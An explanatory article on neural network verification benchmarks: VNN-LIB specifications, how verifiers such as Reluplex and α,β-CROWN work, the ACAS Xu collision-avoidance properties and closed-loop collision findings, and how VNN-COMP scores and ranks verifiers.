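# Benchmarks for neural network verification and neural safety certificates

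## What a verification benchmark contains

Neural network verification applies formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish what a program does, to trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a property for all inputs in a set, or to find an input that violates the property. Developers compare verifiers on benchmarks, which pair networks with properties to check. Many current benchmarks come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020.

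Testing alone cannot settle such properties. The input space is effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample of inputs can still fail on an input between those tested. For example, changes to pixels too small for a person to notice can switch an image classifier's answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness, which affects even the most accurate networks, as still unresolved.

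### The verification problem

A trained network is a fixed function f. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem with a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property holds if

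for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

For a classifier, X might contain every image within a distance ε of one chosen image, and Y every output in which the correct label scores higher than all the others. This property, called local robustness, means that no small change to the chosen input changes the classifier's answer. For a controller, X might be a range of sensor readings and Y the commands that stay within a hard safety limit.

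Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that deciding the statement is NP-complete even when the network has only ReLU activations and the property consists of simple upper and lower bounds. In the worst case, an exact verifier's search can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so a benchmark has to set a time limit.

### Networks, specifications and instances

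An instance consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 images to check it on. The latest competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. Benchmarks vary widely in size. One benchmark of sentence classifiers has 1,080 instances with a time limit of 20 seconds each, while one on control tasks has only 12 instances.

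The network is supplied as an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which stores its weights and a graph of its operations. Developers usually train the network in another framework and convert it to ONNX, so a proof applies to the converted network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody verifies the conversion. ONNX also lacks a formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence. A working group has been writing exact definitions for part of the format since 2024, but it has announced no release date, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026).

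The specification is a separate text file, in a language called VNN-LIB, that lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Newcomers often stumble here, because the file describes the counterexample and not the property. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that its output y never exceeds 1.5. The conditions in the file then look like this:

```
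(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.5))
```

The verifier looks for an input that makes all three lines true at once. The answer "sat", for satisfiable, means that such an input exists and the property fails. The answer "unsat" means that no such input exists and the property holds. VNN-LIB takes this convention and most of its syntax from the language of SMT solvers, general-purpose programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical formulas.

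Whoever writes the specification has to negate the property by hand, which is easy to get wrong. For a classifier with ten labels, local robustness requires the correct label to score higher than all nine others. A counterexample is an input on which one or more of the nine ties with or beats the correct label, so the specification needs nine conditions joined by "or". If the writer joins them with "and" instead, the file describes only inputs on which all nine tie with or beat the correct label at once, which are much rarer. A correct verifier could then answer "unsat" even if a tiny change to the pixels would make the network misclassify the image.

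### Soundness, completeness and ground truth

A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, and return "unknown" on some instances. Liu and colleagues attribute this to approximation. Finding the exact set of outputs that a network can produce takes a lot of computation, so these methods compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because the true outputs may still all lie inside Y.

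Ground truth is the correct answer to an instance, known independently of the verifiers under test. Most verification benchmarks, unlike sets of labelled photographs, come without it, because finding the answer is the verifiers' task. A program can therefore score well with answers it has not proved. SobolBox, an entrant in 2026, samples inputs, runs an optimizer from the most promising ones, and answers "unsat" if the outputs it has seen indicate that no violation is possible. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On two benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' results, SobolBox solved every instance, as the winning verifier did, and 79 of its answers were "unsat". It received two penalties on another benchmark.

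### How verifiers work: an example with two ReLUs

Most verifiers combine a search for counterexamples with some method of proof. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to follow the steps:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1].

This function is the absolute value of x, so its outputs fill the interval [0, 1]. The verifier must work from the weights alone. Let the property be y ≤ 1.5.

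A quick first step is a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attack starts from an input, computes which direction to move it to bring the output closer to a violation, takes a step that way, and moves the input back into the allowed set if it has left it. At x = 0.3 the output rises with x, so the attack increases x until it reaches the edge at x = 1, where the output is 1. From a negative start it ends at x = −1, with the same output. Neither run finds a violation, but this does not prove that the property holds for the inputs the attack did not visit.

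The next step is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values, starting from the input set. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2] for the output. That interval contains every true output, but it also contains values above 1.5, so the instance stays undecided. The upper bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for both ReLUs depending on the same x, and an output of 2 would need x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time.

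Branch and bound fixes this by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounding each separately. In this example, the verifier can split the inputs at x = 0. On [0, 1], the first ReLU lies in [0, 1] and the second is exactly 0 because −x is never positive, so the output lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], the first ReLU is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so the output again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover the whole input set and the output stays below 1.5 on both, so the verifier can return "unsat".

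One split was enough here because it fixed the sign of both ReLUs' inputs. In general, each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative has two cases, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Much of the work in designing modern verifiers therefore goes into avoiding splits, for example by computing tighter bounds. Linear bound propagation, the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron by a linear function of x instead of a constant. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because x cancels, which proves the property without a split.

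In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a general optimization solver does the case analysis. The encoding gives each ReLU a variable d that is either 0 or 1. For a = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], four inequalities suffice: a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ d, and a ≤ x + 1 − d. Setting d = 1 forces a = x, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. The solver then maximizes the output over all permitted values and finds a maximum of 1. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses MILP for its small control networks, on the grounds that more advanced methods, built for image classifiers, do worse at that size.

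The competition results show roughly how much each stage contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, runs a PGD attack and then linear bound propagation, without any splitting. In the main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, 27 per cent of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not, but simple methods are evidently much more effective at finding violations than at proving that there are none.

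If the property is instead y ≤ 0.9, the last line of the specification becomes y > 0.9, and the PGD attack that started at x = 0.3 succeeds at x = 1, where the output is 1. The verifier returns "sat" with x = 1 as the counterexample, without needing any bounds or splits.

### Why "sat" and "unsat" differ as evidence

Anyone can check the "sat" answer by replaying it. One feeds x = 1 to the network, reads off an output of 1, and sees that 1 is greater than 0.9. It does not matter how the verifier found the input or whether its code is full of bugs. (Rounding can blur the check when an output lies very close to the limit.)

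An "unsat" result without a proof includes nothing that can be rerun to check it. Anyone who relies on it has to trust that the verifier computed correct bounds, that its splits covered every case, and that rounding errors in millions of arithmetic operations did not change the result. Isac and colleagues observe that verifiers are as prone to errors as any other program. Many verifiers also treat the network as a function on the real numbers, although the deployed network computes with limited-precision floating-point numbers.

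The remedy is to have the verifier output its proof. The proof of y ≤ 1.5 would fit on two lines, one for each half of the input set. Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs for larger networks. Each proof is a tree that forks at the case splits, and a branch typically ends in a short list of multipliers. A separate checking program multiplies the network's linear equations by these numbers and adds them up. The result gives some variable a lower bound above its upper bound, which is impossible, so that branch contains no counterexample. Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7 per cent to the verifier's work on a set of aircraft networks.

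Producing proofs can add more overhead in other cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that proofs use a lot of memory and that the verifier must turn off any shortcuts the proof format cannot express. The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point arithmetic, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement with machine-checked guarantees. *TorchLean* (2026) brought bound propagation into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The competition does not yet require proofs for "unsat" answers, but its organizers list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

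### Safety certificates

Some benchmarks concern a system that changes over time, such as a vehicle or a robot with its controller. A safety certificate is a function of the system's state whose values mark out a safe region, the set of states from which the system stays safe. For a car approaching a wall, the state includes speed as well as distance, because a slow car two metres away can still stop, while a fast one twenty metres away may not be able to. A valid safe region contains no state that already violates the safety constraint, and it is forward invariant, meaning that a system starting inside the region never leaves it. Engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but training doesn't guarantee that the region is valid. A verifier can provide that guarantee if the benchmark's designers combine the certificate, the system's dynamics and its controller into a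 single network. The input set is then the entire range of states under consideration, whereas local robustness would cover only a small neighbourhood of one input.

### What a benchmark can measure

Speed is the easiest thing to measure with a benchmark, but it depends on the machine and on practical details such as start-up time. In 2026, the entrants' start-up times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, which can be longer than an instance takes to solve.

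The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to the difficulty of an instance. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 152 of 180 on the CORA benchmark, whose largest networks have about 1.1 million. Time limits averaged 20 minutes for the VGGNet16 instances and 30 seconds for the CORA instances, and some of the VGGNet16 specifications let only one pixel vary. A claim that a verifier "scales" to a certain network size means little without the time limit and the size of the input set.

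The number of answers doesn't show whether they are correct. Anyone can detect a wrong "sat" by replaying the counterexample, but a wrong "unsat" can be detected only if someone has a counterexample or the benchmark's designers knew the answer from the start.

Whether a benchmark result supports a real safety claim depends mostly on things outside the benchmark. Cordeiro and colleagues divide such a claim into three steps: the network has the stated property; the property keeps its intended meaning when real objects are turned into numbers and outputs are turned back into decisions; and the whole system is safe as a result. A verifier checks the first step. The second can fail in ordinary cases, such as when an input represents a yes-or-no switch coded as 0 or 1. Specifications commonly let such an input take any value between 0 and 1, because listing the separate cases makes verification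 much slower. A verifier may then return a counterexample that is valid under the specification but sets the switch to 0.97, a position the real switch does not have.

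## ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor data about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. Engineers built 45 small neural networks for an early prototype, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used them in *Reluplex* to test a new verifier of the same name. The networks and the ten properties from that paper are now a standard test. All 13 entrants in the 2026 competition have results on them, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives MATLAB users a worked example.

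### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's developers originally computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

The smaller size created a new certification problem. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input in the continuous range that a network accepts.

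Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- the speed of the ownship, in feet per second
- the speed of the intruder, in feet per second

The choice of network also depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time, which gives 45 networks.

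The five outputs are scores for the five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, unlike most classifiers, which choose the highest. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total, and about 13,000 parameters.

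### Reluplex

These networks are tiny by current standards, but in 2017 they were about ten times larger than any that existing methods had verified. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a verifier that tried every combination could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may lie outside their allowed limits, and it repairs the out-of-limit values one at a time. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and let the pair temporarily violate the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs these violations the same way it repairs values outside their limits. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting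 about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

In the first comparison, Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers had four hours for each of eight simple questions about two of the networks. The best of the five, the optimization solver Gurobi, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

### The ten properties

The main experiment used ten properties that describe sensible behaviour in particular situations. The last column gives the 2017 results.

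| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested in 2017 | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, 4 unfinished |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all |
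| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advisory is strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Advisory is not a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Advisory is clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
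| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Advisory is strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

Property 3 applies when the distance ρ is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, θ is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, ψ is at least 3.10 radians, the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. Since π radians is a half turn, a ψ of at least 3.10 means that the aircraft are flying almost straight at each other. The property sets no upper limits on ψ or the speeds, so the system's limits of π radians and 1,200 feet per second apply.

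A counterexample is a state within these ranges for which clear of conflict has the lowest score. With clear of conflict as output 0, the specification reads:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 1500))
(assert (<= X[0] 1800))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.06))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))
(assert (<= X[2] 3.141592))
(assert (>= X[3] 980))
(assert (<= X[3] 1200))
(assert (>= X[4] 960))
(assert (<= X[4] 1200))
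(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

The four output conditions must all be true at once, so they are joined with "and", whereas local robustness needs "or". The competition's files contain the same ranges in rescaled units because the networks take scaled inputs. An instance consists of this specification, one of the 45 networks and a time limit, so the specification gives 45 instances, one per network.

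### Why there are 186 instances

The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The 2017 experiment had 171 because Katz and colleagues left out nine networks for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4. They used all 45 in later work, and the competition followed them.

For properties 3 and 4, a "sat" answer on the added instances does not necessarily mean that the network gives bad advice. The three omitted networks are those for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. With that much time left, clear of conflict may well be the right advice even if the intruder is straight ahead. In the 2026 results, these three networks appear to be the only ones that violate either property.

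That reading assumes that the instances are sorted by property and then by network. Ladner and colleagues list them only by number, but the answers fit that order. On that assumption, 34 of the benchmark's 47 violations are of property 2 on networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They judged such violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Another 11 are on networks they left out, and the last two are of properties 7 and 8. The violation of property 8 was a real defect, because the network disagreed with the lookup table. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. The benchmark still has a violation of property 8, which is useful for testing verifiers but is not evidence about any later version of the system.

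The 2017 and 2026 results also differ slightly. Katz and colleagues reported violations of property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, while the 2026 entrants found counterexamples for only 34 of those networks. Katz and colleagues had warned that their floating-point arithmetic did not guarantee soundness, so one of the original counterexamples may have come from a rounding error. A small difference between the original queries and the competition's files could also explain the discrepancy.

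### From days to seconds

The original solving times ranged from seconds to days. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours on each of the 41 networks it finished for property 1, and 50 hours on a single network for property 6. The time limit is now 116 seconds per instance, because the competition caps each benchmark at six hours in total and this one has 186 instances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same cap for 2025.

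Most verifiers now finish well within the time limit. Vibecheck, which came second overall in 2026, proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds, about 21,000 times faster than Reluplex. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle. Property 1 is now known to hold on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex did not finish. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because both newer verifiers use graphics processors, but most of their methods were also developed after 2017.

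### Whether the benchmark still separates verifiers

These are the 2026 results, with 139 properties that hold and 47 that do not. The last column counts wrong answers and invalid counterexamples.

| Verifier | "Unsat" (of 139) | "Sat" (of 47) | Solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% | 0 |
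| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 98.4% | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 96.2% | 0 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 95.7% | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 95.2% | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 84.4% | 0 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 63.4% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 45.7% | 46 |

ACAS Xu no longer separates the best verifiers. Three have perfect results, and six more solved at least 95 per cent. The networks and properties have also been public for nine years, so developers have had time to tune their verifiers to them.

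The benchmark remains useful for less mature verifiers. SuperSimple, which propagates bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, but none of the 45 instances of property 1. Property 1 allows every possible angle between the aircraft, and without splitting, bounds over such a large input set are too loose to prove anything. The benchmark can also expose bugs. All 46 of Agate's penalties were for counterexamples, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output.

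SobolBox, which does not prove its "unsat" answers, solved more instances than n2v or SuperSimple and received no penalties. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a tool can cover the input space well enough by sampling and optimization to guess correctly most of the time. A high score on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

ReLUSplitter, another benchmark in the competition, makes instances from ACAS Xu and other sources harder by rewriting their networks.

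### What the properties leave out

Most of the properties cover a very small part of the situations an aircraft could meet. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input space, calculated by multiplying the fractions of each input's range that it allows. Only property 7 covers the whole input space, and it applies to one network, which violates it.

Some of the properties cover situations in which the advisory could not make a difference. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, no turn that the system can advise would keep them apart. The property is still a reasonable check that the network has learned to recognize a head-on encounter.

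More fundamentally, each property concerns only one advisory, but an encounter can last for minutes, with a new advisory every second. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and each advisory determines which network gives the next one. Open-loop verification checks a network alone, while closed-loop verification checks it together with the system it controls, here the moving aircraft.

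### A closed-loop test finds collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors make no errors, and the ownship keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. It counts as a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

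Their method does not analyse the inside of a network at all. Before each advisory, it rounds the relative position, the speeds and the ownship's heading to the nearest cell of a grid. There are then only finitely many different inputs, and running the network on each of them shows what it would advise. The search works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small sets, about 1.27 million of them on the first grid.
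2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory the ownship was following.
3. Keep only those earlier states in which the networks would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which shows that no encounter leads to that set of collisions, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter.

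If the search reached a starting point, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision did not happen again, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The first search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also produced collisions. In one encounter, a slow ownship turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. In a second, more worrying encounter, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers.

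Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They proved in 32 minutes that no collision is possible when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This proof covers only the system with rounding, not the original networks. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, then did the same for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking. The same-altitude encounters produced an average of 17 collisions per batch, and the shrinking-separation encounters produced 0.07. In the shrinking-separation simulations, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward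 search found a case at 964.1 feet per second.

The collisions are strong evidence because anyone can replay them, but they involve an early prototype. Bak and Tran tested the networks and not the original table, so the results do not show whether the compression or the underlying policy was at fault. The collisions do not contradict the open-loop results, because none of the properties that verifiers have proved of the networks rules out a collision. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed-loop problems of this kind, and Sasaki and colleagues describe its neural-network category as complementary to VNN-COMP.

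### The isomorphic and monotonic variants

The 2026 competition added two benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, each with 50 instances and a time limit of about 100 seconds per instance. Both are still open-loop and exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues' more expressive specification language, which lets one specification refer to several networks or apply the same network more than once.

The organizers had not obtained descriptions of either benchmark when they published their report, so the purpose of each can only be inferred from its name and format. The isomorphic benchmark probably compares networks with the same structure, for example to check that their outputs stay close. The monotonic one probably checks whether increasing some input always moves an output in the same direction, which requires comparing the network's outputs on two inputs. The original ten properties cannot express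 either requirement, since each concerns one network's outputs on one input at a time.

Comparisons like these are harder to verify because the verifier has to reason about two networks at once, which for ACAS Xu means 600 ReLUs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues similarly placed two copies of a network side by side and tried to prove that small input changes never change the outputs much, anywhere in the input space. They succeeded only on small networks.

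The isomorphic benchmark separates the leading verifiers better than the original, on which α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck tied and CORA missed only two instances. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. PyRAT found none of the four counterexamples, while Vibecheck and CORA found all four but proved fewer properties than PyRAT. The monotonic benchmark is much less informative. All 50 of its instances have counterexamples, so it does not test whether a verifier can prove properties, and four of the five verifiers with results solved every instance.

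## How VNN-COMP turns benchmarks into a ranking

VNN-COMP combines the results on ACAS Xu and its other benchmarks into one score for each verifier. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 points and Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6. These totals depend on how many instances each verifier solved, which benchmarks the participants voted for, and how much each instance counts.

### From proposals to a set of benchmarks

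The competition takes about five months. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the 2026 competition in February. New benchmarks were due on 8 May, a vote on them was set for 29 May, final verifiers were due on 30 June, and results were due at a conference in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. Some dates slipped, and the last verifiers arrived in mid-July. Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers, because the Stony Brook and Vanderbilt teams entered two each.

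Anyone can propose a benchmark. Proposers in 2026 included Collins Aerospace, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and several teams that also entered verifiers. On their website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, the organizers ask proposers for the networks, the specifications and a way to generate instances from a random seed. A new seed gives new instances, so the organizers can hold back the final test set until the teams have fixed their verifiers' settings. This does not work for every benchmark; the 186 ACAS Xu instances, for example, are the same each year.

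The teams that enter verifiers then vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark goes into the regular track, which decides the main ranking, if at least half of the teams vote for it. Any other benchmark with at least one vote goes into the extended track, which has a separate ranking. In 2026, every benchmark received at least one vote. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245.

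The vote tends to keep new kinds of problem out of the main ranking. Four of the 2026 benchmarks are written only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the new specification language, and all four ended up in the extended track. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had results on all six extended benchmarks.

Proposers also set the time limits. Each benchmark has a six-hour cap, so they must choose between many quick instances, as in the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP, and a few slow ones, as in VGGNet16. Both use the full six hours, while Cersyve, the small set of control tasks, uses about 0.3 hours. According to Ladner and colleagues' report, two benchmarks exceeded the cap in 2026. LinearizeNN, on a controller for taxiing aircraft, had 15 hours, and ml4acopf, on power grids, had 11.5.

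### Points for each answer

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is "sat" or "unsat". A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores zero. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

Most instances come without a ground truth, so a verifier that answers "sat" has to supply a counterexample, which the organizers replay. If no verifier supplies a valid counterexample for an instance, "unsat" counts as correct.

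This rule can reward an unproved answer. On cGAN, a benchmark of image generators with 21 instances, the other verifiers together found 12 counterexamples and proved eight properties, leaving one instance undecided. SobolBox, which guesses its "unsat" answers from samples, received credit for nine such answers. One of the nine must have been for the undecided instance, because 12 of the other 20 instances have known counterexamples. SobolBox still finished the benchmark with a negative score, because it earned 190 points from 19 credited answers but lost 300 to two penalties.

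Earlier competitions gave bonus points for speed. *vnncomp2021 results*, the published score files for 2021, include an ACAS Xu instance on which nnenum finished in 6.4 seconds and earned 12 points. Venus2 took 10.5 seconds and earned 11, and three slower verifiers, one of them α,β-CROWN at 64.8 seconds, earned 10 each. The 2025 and 2026 competitions had no such bonus, so a verifier that answered just before the time limit earned as much as one that answered immediately. The organizers still measure each verifier's start-up time, but they use it only to adjust the time limits.

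### How much one instance is worth

The organizers convert the points on each benchmark to a scale with a maximum of 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (the verifier's points) / (the highest points of any verifier on that benchmark)

The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores. Every benchmark has the same maximum, so an instance in a small benchmark is worth much more than one in a large benchmark. Cersyve and safeNLP are the two extremes among the regular benchmarks. In 2026, at least one verifier solved all the instances of each, which gives these values:

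| | Cersyve | safeNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12 | 1,080 |
| Highest points | 120 | 10,800 |
| Value of one correct answer | 8.3 | 0.09 |
| Cost of one wrong answer | 125 | 1.4 |

One Cersyve instance therefore counts as much as 90 safeNLP instances. PyRAT, which came third overall, lost 8.3 points by missing one Cersyve instance and 3.1 points by missing 33 safeNLP instances.

Without scaling, a verifier's overall rank would depend heavily on one small type of sentence classifier, because SafeNLP contains 32 per cent of the instances in the regular track. Scaling prevents this, but it makes the ranking sensitive to a handful of instances in the small benchmarks.

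A wrong answer on Cersyve cannot lower a verifier's score by the full 125 points, because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero. The verifier nnenum found three Cersyve counterexamples and received one penalty, which left it with −120 points. Ladner and colleagues list its score there as 0, and its benchmark scores add up to its overall total of 489.3 only if Cersyve counts as zero. A verifier that solved 11 instances and got the twelfth wrong would also score zero, instead of the 91.7 points it would have received for answering "unknown" on the twelfth.

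Once a verifier's score on a benchmark reaches zero, further wrong answers on that benchmark do not lower it. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances, worth 9,630 points, but received 86 penalties of 150 points each. These reduced its safeNLP score to 0, as 65 penalties would have. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89.2, enough to overtake PyRAT for third place by about one point. Agate received 661 penalties on safeNLP and also scored 0.

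Scores also depend on which other verifiers enter. On ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers built from transformers, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 instances, more than any other verifier except ACT. ACT answered "unsat" on all 200. That was surprising for a verifier that came tenth overall, but nobody supplied a counterexample, so all 200 answers counted as correct. α,β-CROWN's 123 answers were therefore worth 61.5 points, but would have been worth 100 if ACT had not entered.

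### The 2025 and 2026 rankings

These are the results of the regular track in 2026, with each verifier's place in 2025 if it took part that year. The maximum score was 2,400.

| Place in 2026 | Verifier | Score | Instances solved (of 3,373) | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 2 |
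| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | – |

The 2025 ranking comes from Kaulen and colleagues, who also give a second one in which NNV and nnenum swap places. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that the organizers would publish two sets of results because some counterexamples were valid only on certain hardware.

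α,β-CROWN also won the extended track in 2026, with the maximum of 600 points. Vibecheck had 574 and PyRAT 478.

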